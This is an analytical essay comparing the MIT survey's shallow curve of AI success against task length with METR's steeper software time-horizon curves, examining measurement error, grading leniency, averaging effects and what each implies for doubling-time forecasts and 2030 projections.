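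The Remote Labor Index has a completion time and a price for each project, so it could also be used to estimate how success rates change with project length. In 2025, a score of 2.5% meant only six successes in 240 projects, too few for a useful estimate. A score of 41.3% means about 99 successes, which is enough to compare short projects with long ones, although the estimate would still be rough and the mix of fields would have to be similar at each length.

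## Could the shallow curve come from the way it was measured?

Errors in the reported task lengths probably flattened the MIT survey's curve, and the true slope is likely closer to −0.4 or −0.5 than to the measured −0.27. The survey's short written format may also have reduced the measured effect of length. Together these problems could explain a good part of the gap between the survey and METR's software tasks, but probably not all of it.

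### Which slopes can be compared

Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of −0.27 with a slope of −1.08, which they obtained by refitting the data of Kwa and colleagues. The slopes that METR's published horizons imply for individual models are all steeper than −1.08, ranging from −1.35 to −2.3.

One possible reason the curve looks shallow is a difference in units. METR uses natural logarithms, which give a typical model a slope of about 1 in magnitude. Zhao put it at 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on METR's first suite. A slope of −1.08 in natural logarithms equals about −2.5 per tenfold increase in task length. The survey's equations use base-10 logarithms, yet Mertens and colleagues treat the survey's slope and METR's as if they had the same unit.

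The other possible reason is pooling, since a single curve drawn through the results of many models is flatter than the curve of any one of them. Suppose two models each have a slope of −2, with 50% horizons of one minute and 100 minutes. On one-minute tasks they succeed 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%. The average falls to 50% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on 100-minute tasks. The log-odds of these averages fall by only 1.05 per tenfold increase in task length, about half as fast as for either model. The models in METR's original study had horizons from two seconds to about an hour, so pooling them could easily produce a slope near −1.08.

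Pooling had much less effect on the survey's curve. When Mertens and colleagues let each model have its own level of success, the slope was −0.25, against −0.24 without that adjustment (both figures also allow for the workers' demographics). They also found that individual models' curves were not systematically steeper than the pooled one. The fair comparison is therefore between a slope of about −0.25 in the survey and −1.35 to −2.3 at METR, a wider gap than the fourfold one that Mertens and colleagues set out to explain.

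Their refit rules out one simple explanation for the survey's shallower curve, namely that the survey has almost no tasks that take a few seconds. METR's suite has many, and nearly every recent model passes them, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, between 2 and 30 minutes, can't be the reason either, because about 80% of the survey's ratings are for tasks between half an hour and 25 hours, where METR's curve is steep.

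### How errors in length flatten a curve

Workers estimated the survey's task lengths, and some of them must have been wrong. When such errors are random, and unrelated to the real length or to the grade, attenuation, the flattening they cause, follows a rule:

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true log lengths ÷ variance of reported log lengths)

The variance of the reported lengths is the variance of the true lengths plus the variance of the errors. The rule for how much these errors flatten the slope is exact for a straight line and slightly understates the flattening of a logistic curve.

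Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether errors in task length could explain the shallow curve. They treated the reported lengths as correct, assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the lengths and fitted the curve again. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was 5.5-fold, so that half of the lengths were at least 5.5 times too long or too short. They call an error of that size implausibly large and conclude that length errors are unlikely to be the explanation.

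The simulation should not start from the reported lengths, because they already contain the workers' errors. Adding more error makes the lengths far more spread out than they were in the survey. With a 5.5-fold median error, the middle 80% of lengths would cover a range of about 2,000-fold, compared with 50-fold in the survey (0.5 to 25 hours).

The rule and the survey's published percentiles give the error actually needed. The figures below are not from the study, and they assume that task lengths are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The assumption is reasonable here because a log-normal distribution with the survey's median and spread would have a mean of 8.8 hours, compared with the survey's mean of 10.6.

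The 50-fold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of reported length is 1.70 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so the reported lengths have a standard deviation of 0.66 and a variance of 0.44. For measurement error to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, true differences in length would have to make up a quarter of that variance.

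- If the reported variance of 0.44 is all real, as in the simulation, errors have to add three times as much, or 1.32. Their standard deviation is then 1.15. The median error is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.77 units, which is about sixfold. The simulation's 5.5 is a little lower because it includes the extra flattening of the logistic curve.
- If the reported variance of 0.44 already includes the errors, 0.11 of it is real and 0.33 is error. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.57 and the median error is 0.39 units, or 2.4-fold.

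The table applies the second calculation to other possible slopes.

| True slope per tenfold increase | Median error needed to measure −0.27 | Real share of the variance | Range of the middle 80% of true lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | none | 100% | 50-fold |
| −0.5 | 2.0-fold | 54% | 18-fold |
| −1.08 | 2.4-fold | 25% | 7-fold |
| −2 | 2.6-fold | about 14% | 4-fold |

Fairly small increases in error can make a much steeper curve look shallow, so the unit of the −1.08 hardly matters here. The last column gives a better reason to doubt that errors fully explain the shallow curve. If the true slope were −1.08, the true lengths of four in five of the survey's tasks would have to fall between about one and seven hours, a very narrow range for a set that includes both restaurant bills and plans for company-wide programmes.

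### How accurate are people's estimates?

Mertens and colleagues did not time anyone doing the tasks, so we have to judge the size of the errors in task length from other work. The closest match is Barry's finding for METR that 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a median error of about 2.0-fold. If the survey's errors were that large, its true slope would be about −0.5.

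Some error would remain even if every worker knew exactly how long a task would take them, because skilled people work at different speeds. On METR's tasks, one person's time typically differed from the task's estimated true length by a factor of 1.7. If the survey's workers vary as much, this alone would make a true slope of −0.37 look like −0.27.

The survey's workers may also have been worse at judging task length than METR's estimators. METR's researchers knew the tasks in detail and could consult experts, while the workers had a description of about 150 words. Even METR's estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data list the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

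People report time more accurately when they have already spent it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, found that developers took 24% longer with AI according to their own reports and 25% longer according to screen recordings of the same work. But averages can agree even when individual reports are far off, and the survey's workers were imagining work they had not done.

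Errors in estimating task length can also make the curve look steeper than it is. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants overestimated how long easy tasks would take them. If people overestimate short tasks more than long ones, the reported lengths cover too narrow a range, and success appears to fall faster with length than it does.

Zhao separates two kinds of random error. In classical error, the kind used in the calculation above, the report is the true length plus noise, so reports vary more than true lengths do. In Berkson error, the true length is the report plus noise. This happens when people give a typical figure, such as "about two hours", for a group of tasks that vary in length. Berkson error doesn't compress the scale of lengths, so it leaves the slope almost unchanged. The survey probably contains both kinds, and adding noise to the data can't show how much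 there is of each.

Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's raw timings, found that extreme times were much more common than in a log-normal distribution. Errors distributed this way have a larger variance than log-normal errors with the same median, so a median error below 2.4-fold could be enough to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27.

Mertens and colleagues compared surveyed workers who passed all four attention checks with those who failed one, and found slopes of −0.267 and −0.272. Careless answering therefore doesn't seem to have flattened the curve, although a careful worker can still misjudge how long a task takes. When they compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank to −0.17. Errors in the time estimates would have this effect, because the comparison removes real differences in length between occupations and leaves the errors in place. But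 the slope would also shrink if occupations with longer tasks had harder ones.

Errors of this size distort METR's curves less because its tasks cover a much wider range of lengths. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put that range at roughly 10,000-fold and reported that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the main results. Barry's correction made the slope of Claude Opus 4.6 only about a third steeper. Correcting for similar errors would nearly double the survey's slope to −0.5, which is still only about a quarter of a typical METR slope of −2.

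### A week of work in 700 words

A reported length can be accurate but describe different work from what the worker graded. The instance for the survey's one-week task, the leadership programme, describes a firm with two sites and a union, and gives a budget of $150,000 and a limit on time away from the job. It asks for the cohort size, a curriculum outline, a plan for involving managers, measures of success and a risk plan, and ends by asking the respondent to describe the design and how to evaluate it.

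The AI could use at most 700 words for this. If the stated week of work is 40 hours, that is about 17 words per hour. Someone who spent a week on the programme would presumably use most of it to talk to managers and the union, find mentors and check costs. The instance supplied some of the results of that work, and the answer could leave out the rest.

*Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, a blog post its author drafted with the help of AI chatbots, is about the April version of the study. It argues that the one-week estimate is much too long and that the survey's 30-minute example is too complex for its stated length. The video session in that example also lasts 30 minutes, so the worker may have reported the length of the session instead of the time needed to plan it. If both objections are right, the short task takes longer than labeled and the long task takes less time.

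The effect on the slope depends on how far the lengths are compressed. The one-week example, a leadership plan, is reported as 480 times as long as the five-minute example, a set of restaurant bills. If a person would need three hours to write the plan as a 700-word description, and the bills really take five minutes, the plan is only 36 times as long. If the same compression applies throughout the survey, a measured slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase in reported length becomes −0.47 per tenfold increase in the length of the work that the workers graded. For the slope to be −1.08, a person would have to finish the plan in about 23 minutes, which seems too short for a competent answer.

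The effects of compression and random errors on the slope multiply. With METR-sized errors on top of this compression, the true slope would be about −0.9, which is close to the pooled −1.08 but still much shallower than the slopes of single METR models. The three-hour figure is a guess, and finding out how long the graded answers take to write would require timing people on the survey's instances.

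Mertens and colleagues kept the answers short so that workers could judge them carefully. The workers checked whether each instance resembled the work, but not whether the reported length matched the answer.

The word limit could instead have made the curve steeper. If workers had expected everything that a week of work produces, they would have failed nearly all 700-word answers to the longest tasks. They accepted 57% of answers at ten hours, so most of them seem to have judged the answers as summaries or plans.

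The survey also asked workers to read the five answers before estimating how long the task would take. A fluent answer might make a task look quick, but that would link good grades to short lengths and make the curve steeper, so it would not explain a shallow curve. In a small pilot, which supplied 0.6% of the ratings, workers gave the length first. Leaving out the pilot changes the slope by only 0.001. Mertens and colleagues also report a slope of −0.262 based only on lengths that workers gave before reading the answers. This is weak evidence because the figure covers all 60,845 ratings, although they say that only the pilot asked for the length first.

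### Lenient or inconsistent graders

Nobody used the answers, so there are no outcomes to check the grades against. For nearly every instance, one worker graded all five answers and reported the length, so the survey can't show how much two workers would disagree about the grades or the length.

Random grading mistakes can flatten a curve, but not enough to explain how shallow this one is. Suppose workers gave the wrong verdict equally often on good and bad answers. To make the curve about four times flatter, they would have to be wrong 37.5% of the time. The measured success rate could then never exceed 62.5%, even if every answer were good, but the survey's curve reaches 70% on five-minute tasks.

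Lenient grading by workers is harder to rule out. If workers accepted half of the bad answers and rejected a quarter of the good ones, the measured success rates would all fall between 50% and 75%, whatever the true rates were. That is about the range of the survey's curve. But if general leniency were hiding a steep curve, stricter standards should make the curve steeper. It became slightly flatter, with a slope of −0.21, when only the top rating counted as success.

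A more serious possibility is that workers were lenient mainly about long tasks. Anyone can check whether a restaurant bill adds up, but the faults of a weak leadership plan may appear only months later. Suppose the 63% success rate for one-hour tasks was right and the true slope was −1.08. Success at ten hours would then be 37%, not the 57% that workers reported, so they would have accepted about a third of the bad answers on ten-hour tasks. With a slope of −2, they would have accepted nearly half. There is no evidence that they did, but the survey had no way to detect it.

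*Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats* also raises this possibility and suggests charity or fatigue as the cause. Fatigue is unlikely, because each worker read at most five answers of 700 words regardless of task length. The post also points out that Prolific, the platform that supplied the workers, advertises to AI developers, so many workers probably guessed that an AI had written the answers. That might have made them harsher or kinder, but it would change the slope only if the effect differed between short and long tasks.

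The slope was steeper when workers saw the answers in a fixed order. But after Mertens and colleagues adjusted those ratings for position, the overall slope was −0.263, so answer order does not explain the shallow curve.

A slope of −0.27 over this range of task lengths would give a pseudo-R² of about 0.006 even if every length and grade were exact, so the survey's very low value of 0.005 is not a sign of bad grading. A slope of −1.08 would give roughly 0.09.

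The contrast with METR, where task length accounts for about 80% of the variation in success, is also smaller than it looks. METR's figure describes averages over many models, on tasks that range from seconds to many hours. chelsea, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calculated the share within each of METR's three task collections and got 48% for HCAST, 27% for the tasks of a few seconds and 1% for RE-Bench, where all tasks are about equally long, so length can explain almost none of the variation.

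### Computing jobs in the survey

The survey's slope for computing jobs is shallow (−0.25 in the April version), which suggests that METR's curves are steep for some reason other than the subject of its tasks. Measurement error could have flattened the survey's slope for these jobs too, but correcting for errors as large as METR's would steepen it only to about −0.5. The slopes from METR's suite and from OpenAI's research tasks are −1.35 or steeper.

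The shallow curve is more likely to come from the form of the test than from its subject. A worker can accept a plan that contains a small mistake, but a small mistake may make a program fail completely.

The measure of length also matters within programming. According to Kwa's note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs. Kwa considers price a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and wrote that he still didn't know why it was unrelated to success.

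## What about broad work could make success fall more slowly?

The most likely reason is that longer office tasks often contain more work but not many more steps that depend on one another, so an AI gets few extra chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Some short tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, which lowers the success rate at the short end of the curve. Weaker evidence suggests that people accept work with flaws that would make it fail an automatic test. Averaging over different kinds of work has too small an effect to explain the gap alone.

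These causes matter only for the part of the gap that remains after allowing for errors in the reported task lengths.

### Longer jobs without longer chains

Mertens and colleagues propose a model in which success depends on linked steps, which an AI has to complete in sequence without a fatal error. The number of linked steps grows with task length:

linked steps = A × (task length)^g

A is a constant. If g is 1, a task ten times longer has ten times as many linked steps, and if g is close to 0, it has only slightly more.

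An AI can complete some number of linked steps before its first fatal error. This number varies, and Mertens and colleagues assume that its base-10 logarithm follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with spread s. The AI succeeds if it can complete at least as many linked steps as the task has. For a logistic distribution, raising a threshold by one unit lowers the log-odds of reaching it by 1/s. A tenfold increase in task length raises the threshold by g, so:

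slope = −g ÷ s

Suppose s is 0.5. If linked steps grow in proportion to task length, the slope is −2, which is typical of METR's tasks. A slope of −0.27 would need a g of 0.135, so a task ten times longer would have only 1.4 times as many linked steps. The survey's one-week leadership plan takes 480 times as long as its five-minute restaurant bills, but it would have only 2.3 times as many linked steps.

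We can't tell from the slope whether g is small or s is large. If g is 1, an s of 3.7 also gives a slope of −0.27. Mertens and colleagues didn't count the steps in their tasks, and they note that their results don't depend on this interpretation.

Splitting work into parallel parts makes success fall more slowly only if a mistake in one part doesn't make the whole task fail, or if the parts are so alike that an AI that can do one can do them all. Suppose a report has ten sections and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If all ten have to be right, the AI succeeds 35% of the time, even if no section depends on another.

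Preparing thirty restaurant bills takes ten times as long as preparing three, but it is hardly more difficult. METR's rules exclude much of this extra length by counting a batch of separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. A worker in the MIT survey would probably report the total time.

Models can do worse when one step depends on another. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. In some chores the model had to put two objects in place, in any order. In others it had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in place. Both kinds of chore have two subgoals, but all six models did worse when one subgoal had to come first. One model, JEV, completed 70.8% of the two-object chores but at most 18.8% of each fixed-order type. The order may not explain the whole difference, because heating an object also requires finding and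 using an appliance.

Success can fall much more slowly when later steps rarely depend on earlier ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs of up to 20 subtasks, in which an agent sends requests to simulated business software. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. They passed 74% of the 20-subtask jobs that at least one model passed, and 61% of all 20-subtask jobs. If subtasks had failed independently, at the same rates as when models attempted them alone, the models would have passed only 41% of the jobs in the first group.

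Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, they graded only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, and they had deliberately made few subtasks depend on each other. Successful runs of a 20-subtask job typically took only 14 actions. They describe this as a grading artifact, but a manager who reads only the final report grades in much the same way. Second, they think competence carries over, because a model that handles the early subtasks in one simulated setting tends to handle the later ones.

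The best evidence from more realistic tasks comes from Khanal and colleagues. In their benchmark, the average score fell by half as tasks got longer in software engineering but barely fell in document processing. Programs scored both kinds of task, so lenient human graders can't explain the flat curve for documents. Some of the longest document tasks required combining five related software specifications into one and resolving their contradictions. A person needs hours to read and compare the specifications, but an agent can open all five in a few actions.

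The survey's slopes by job family don't clearly support this explanation. Computing tasks, which presumably have more linked steps than most office work, had a slope of −0.29 in the July version, close to the survey's average. The steepest slope, −0.39, was for personal care and service.

### Errors that a reader can accept

Even if a longer task has more places to go wrong, small mistakes may not matter. One wrong line can make a program fail its test, but a manager may accept a training plan with one weak paragraph. The table shows the chance of success if an AI gets each part of a job right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

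| Parts in the job | No flawed parts allowed | One flawed part allowed | One part in five may be flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 96% |

Allowing a fixed number of flaws only delays the fall in success, but allowing a fixed share can prevent it, because the share of flawed parts in a large job is usually close to its average of 10%.

Tolerance for flaws doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shallow curve, because stricter standards didn't make the survey's curve steeper. Partial credit also did little to flatten the curve in Khanal and colleagues' benchmark. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.81 to 0.59, while the share of tasks completed in full fell from 76% to 52%.

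Programmers graded AI-written code more strictly than automatic tests did. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers.

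Maintainers' decisions are also inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the pass rate was still 24 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers. The result was much the same when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

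The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and sometimes for not fixing the problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found similar problems in agents' code for 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked, but people couldn't use it as it was because of its formatting, test coverage or general quality.

People who have to maintain the result apply standards that automatic tests leave out. The survey's workers may have been more forgiving than these maintainers, because they never had to use the answers. A standard that is equally strict at every task length would lower the success curve without changing its slope, and neither METR study shows whether human grading changes the slope. The tasks in the larger study cover too narrow a range of lengths, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them to estimate horizons.

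An agent can also recover from its own errors while it works. By simple multiplication, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that recovery can raise success well above this baseline. It cites SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Recovery can't explain the MIT survey's curve, because the models there wrote a single answer and had no chance to test it.

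### Short tasks that fail anyway

An AI may lack information, misjudge what the reader wants or be unable to use a necessary tool. If such failures are equally common at every task length, the success rate is well below 100% even for the shortest tasks.

Visual computer use is a clear example. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of nine existing benchmarks, found that models had much shorter time horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen than on software tasks. In OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that can't click reliably will fail many tasks that take a person a few seconds.

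Such failures lower the left end of the curve but don't prevent a fall at the right end. The table compares the survey's curve with two invented ones. In each invented curve, the AI fails a fixed share of tasks at every length, and its success on the rest has a slope of −2.

| | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | 68% | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 30% always fail, 10-hour horizon on the rest | 68% | 62% | 35% | 8% |
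| 35% always fail, 100-hour horizon on the rest | 65% | 64% | 57% | 33% |

The first invented curve matches the survey up to about an hour and then falls much too fast. The second matches up to ten hours, but it requires a 100-hour horizon on the tasks that don't always fail. By comparison, the best horizons on METR's suite were a few hours in August 2025, when the survey's newest models came out. The second curve also bends sharply downwards on the longest tasks, whereas Mertens and colleagues found that success in the survey kept falling in a nearly straight line.

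Missing information probably doesn't explain the models' failures on short tasks in the survey, because the researchers checked that each instance contained everything needed to complete it. Newer models in the survey avoided some of these failures, so not all of them are permanent. In real workplaces, where AI often lacks context, success rates on short tasks could be lower than in the survey.

### Hours of work and difficulty

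A task can take a person a long time because it is difficult or because there is a lot of it. Human time predicts AI success well only if longer tasks are also harder.

Length predicted difficulty very poorly in one of the benchmarks METR compared. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Assuming typical lengths of 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is about −0.5 per tenfold increase in length. Extending that trend would put the model's 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, and METR decided that a time horizon wasn't an appropriate measure for this work.

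Long videos often contain parts irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered success by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of basic steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video.

This evidence is indirect because video length isn't the same as human time. A person can skip to the relevant part of a video. But the same problem could affect office tasks that take a person longer mainly because there is more to read or write.

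METR also excluded any benchmark on which more than half of the models had slopes shallower than about −0.83 per tenfold increase in length, because it considered the link between length and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. The survey's slope of −0.27 is much shallower than this, and so is the slope of −0.5 obtained by correcting for errors as large as METR's.

The link between human time and AI success was also strong outside ordinary software work. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, success fell even more steeply with human time than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder in ways other than being longer. Human time also predicted success on contest mathematics. The problems in both fields were chosen or designed to range from easy to hard, and the longer ones tend to need more insight as well as more time.

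Part of METR's steep slope could come from the same kind of selection. In Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the model completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues ordered the subtasks from simplest to hardest, so the longest tasks seem to have been harder from the start. They interpret the rise as a sign that agents persist in early mistakes. Both explanations could be true, but persistence alone wouldn't explain why early failures are so much more common on long tasks.

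*The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects more broadly to using time as a common scale for difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay also argues that METR's tasks are all precisely specified and automatically checkable, which tends to make them easier for AI than problems whose solutions nobody knows how to recognise. That would affect the level of success more directly than how steeply it falls with task length.

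A flat curve doesn't mean that all tasks are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if tasks vary widely in difficulty but human time doesn't predict which are hard, then either difficulty is unpredictable or researchers have chosen the wrong predictor. Mertens and colleagues also asked workers how difficult each task was. Comparing those answers with success rates at each length would help to separate the volume of work from its difficulty.

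### Averaging over easy and hard work

A survey of many kinds of work includes some that AI does well and some that it does badly, and averaging them flattens the curve. The survey's curve meets Zhao's condition for a mixture of constant hazard rates, so averaging could in principle explain its shape, but only if the spread between kinds of work were very large.

Suppose every kind of work has a curve with the same slope, b, but its own 50% horizon. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithms of the horizons follow a bell curve with standard deviation d, so d measures the spread in powers of ten. At any task length, the log-odds of success then vary between kinds of work with a standard deviation of |b| × d. Averaging the logistic curve over this spread gives the average success rate. Nguyen and Fithian average over tasks of unequal difficulty in the same way.

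No simple exact formula exists for this average, but there is a good approximation. The logistic curve stays within about one percentage point of a cumulative bell curve that is 1.7 times as wide as the standard one. Averaging a cumulative bell curve over a bell-shaped spread gives another cumulative bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the two variances, here 1.7² + b²d². The curve therefore becomes wider, and its slope shallower, by a factor of √(1 + b²d² ÷ 1.7²). Since 1 ÷ 1.7² is 0.346:

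averaged slope = b ÷ √(1 + 0.346 × b² × d²)

The table applies the formula to a slope of −2 within each kind of work.

| Spread of horizons, d | One standard deviation as a multiple | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2.00 |
| 1 | 10-fold | −1.30 |
| 2 | 100-fold | −0.78 |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | −0.55 |
| 6 | 1,000,000-fold | −0.28 |

When the spread d is large, the averaged slope is close to −1.7 ÷ d, however steep the separate curves are. So d would have to be about 6 for averaging alone to produce the survey's −0.27. The survey's models had an overall 50% horizon of about 100 hours. With a d of 6, their horizon would be less than half a second for about a sixth of all kinds of work, and more than 100 million hours for another sixth.

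The differences METR measured are much smaller, such as the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use. If half of all work had a horizon 100 times shorter than the other half, d would be 1, and the averaged slope would be about −1.3. Paid work varies more than these benchmarks do, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude, but a standard deviation of six orders of magnitude is implausible.

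Averaging could matter more when combined with the survey's measurement problems. If errors as large as METR's hide a true slope of −0.5, a d of 3.3 would be enough. If the workers also graded much less work than the reported times suggest, so that the true slope was about −0.9, d would only have to be 1.7, a 50-fold standard deviation, which is within the range METR expects.

If averaging over varied tasks were an important reason for the slower fall, narrower groups of tasks should have steeper curves than the whole survey. The curves for job families and single occupations are not steeper, although errors in task length could hide the effect, and even one occupation combines tasks of very different difficulty. A better test would collect ratings for one narrow kind of work, such as drafting training plans, at many lengths.

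## How does the steepness of the curve change a forecast?

The flatter the curve, the more a small rise in success rates lengthens the time horizon. A forecast of horizons can therefore show very fast growth while success rates rise slowly. The leading models' 50% horizon doubles slightly faster on the MIT survey's tasks than on METR's software tasks, but their log-odds of success rise about six times as fast on METR's tasks.

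### The doubling-time formula

Mertens and colleagues treat progress as a constant yearly gain in log-odds at every task length, which raises the whole curve without tilting it. As the curve rises, the point where it crosses 50% moves towards longer tasks. A gain of 0.3 moves that point by a full tenfold step if the slope is −0.3, but by only 0.15 of a step if the slope is −2. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold step, so:

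doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 × |slope| ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

For frontier models, the best performers of each period, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.308 and a yearly gain of 0.411. The formula then gives a doubling time of 2.7 months, which matches their published figure. With the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months at a slope of −1.08, which they found when they refitted METR's data, and nearly 18 months at a slope of −2. The yearly gain at any given task length is the same in all three cases, so a shorter doubling time need not mean faster progress.

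The formula also converts a doubling time into a yearly gain. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. With a slope of −2 per tenfold increase in task length, which is typical of METR's tasks, the log-odds of success at any given length rise by about 2.5 a year.

| | METR's software tasks | MIT survey |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold increase | −2 | −0.308 |
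| Yearly gain in log-odds | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for ten-hour tasks to reach the success rate that ten-minute tasks have now | 17 months | 16 months |
| Time for tasks of one length to go from 50% to 95% success | 14 months | 7 years |

The delay between models reaching a given success rate on short tasks and reaching it on long ones is about the same in both columns, because it depends only on the doubling time. The time models take to go from unreliable to reliable on a given task depends only on the yearly gain, which differs greatly between the columns. On METR's tasks, models reach 95% on ten-minute tasks before they reach 50% on ten-hour tasks. On the survey's tasks, they would still be at about 63% on ten-minute tasks when they reached 50% on ten-hour ones.

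Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve that shifts up very slightly would have an extremely short doubling time, with virtually no additional automation. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. The choice matters because the two measures show opposite trends in their results as the quality standard rises. The doubling time falls from 2.7 months for minimally sufficient answers to 2.4 months for answers as good as an average worker's and 1.6 months for better ones, which looks like faster progress at higher standards. Over the same three standards, the time for the failure rate to halve rises from 2.2–2.8 years to 2.3–3.1 and then 3.2–4.5.

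Errors in the reported task lengths flatten the slope but hardly change the yearly gain, so they make the estimated doubling time too short. If errors as large as METR's have nearly halved the survey's slope, the true doubling time is about five months. Random grading mistakes, and averaging over easy and hard kinds of work, shrink the slope and the yearly gain by about the same factor, so the doubling time is unchanged but the yearly gain is too small. Some of the sixfold difference in gains could therefore come from the survey's breadth.

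### Thirty hours or 1,400 hours

The frontier estimates give an equation for the success rate at any date and task length:

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × years since January 2023 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes)

Mertens and colleagues don't publish the figures below, which come from putting two dates into their equation.

| | Mid-May 2024 | Mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1.5-hour tasks | 60% | 71% |
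| Success on ten-hour tasks | 54% | 66% |
| 50% horizon | about 30 hours | about 1,400 hours |

In 15 months, the success rate rose by 11 or 12 percentage points and the horizon grew 47-fold. The 2025 horizon of 1,400 hours is about eight months of full-time work. Only about one in a hundred of the survey's tasks takes longer than five days, so this figure comes from extending the line far beyond the data. It also has no practical meaning, since nobody can deliver eight months of work in a 700-word answer.

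Small changes in the estimates change such a horizon a lot. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope change over time, the equation fitted the ratings equally well but implied a horizon of about 1,900 hours for August 2025. In the April version of the study, the frontier models had a 50% success rate on one-week tasks by the third quarter of 2025. If that means a 40-hour week, the July version's estimate is about 35 times as long. On tasks of three to four hours, the two versions differ by only about four points for the same quarter (65% and 69%).

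Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking for misleading jumps in horizon by comparing the older and newer AI on tasks at both of their horizon lengths. In the survey, success rose from 50% to 63% on 30-hour tasks and from 37% to 50% on 1,400-hour tasks. With a slope of −2, the same 47-fold jump in horizon would have raised success on the 30-hour tasks from 50% to 97%.

METR's longest horizon estimates are also very uncertain, in this case because its suite has few long tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

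### The MIT projections for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will write minimally sufficient answers to most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. They project 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better-than-average quality. They expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035.

The success rate rises more slowly as it nears 100%, even though its log-odds rise by the same amount each year. The failure rate at a given task length halves in roughly 0.69 ÷ (yearly log-odds gain × success rate) years, or about 2.4 years at 70% success. This is why the published halving times range from 2.2 to 2.8 years for tasks of five minutes to 24 hours.

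The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the period that Mertens and colleagues analysed. According to their equation, it would reach eight hours in spring 2027, but the 95% horizon would not reach eight hours until early 2031.

These projections extend 15 months of progress over more than four further years, assuming that the yearly gain and the slope stay the same. Mertens and colleagues found no clear change in the slope over the period they observed, which supports assuming a constant slope for that period. The projections also assume that the logistic curve still holds near 100%, where there is little data. A Weibull curve gave similar results, but both curves can rise to 100%. If workers would reject some answers whatever their quality, success would level off below that.

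Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may become too expensive and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. Later developments cast doubt on whether the projections are an upper bound.

### Progress since August 2025

The survey's newest models came out in August 2025, so it can't show whether later models have kept to the projection. To show how fast later models have improved, the table converts success rates from other tests into yearly gains in log-odds.

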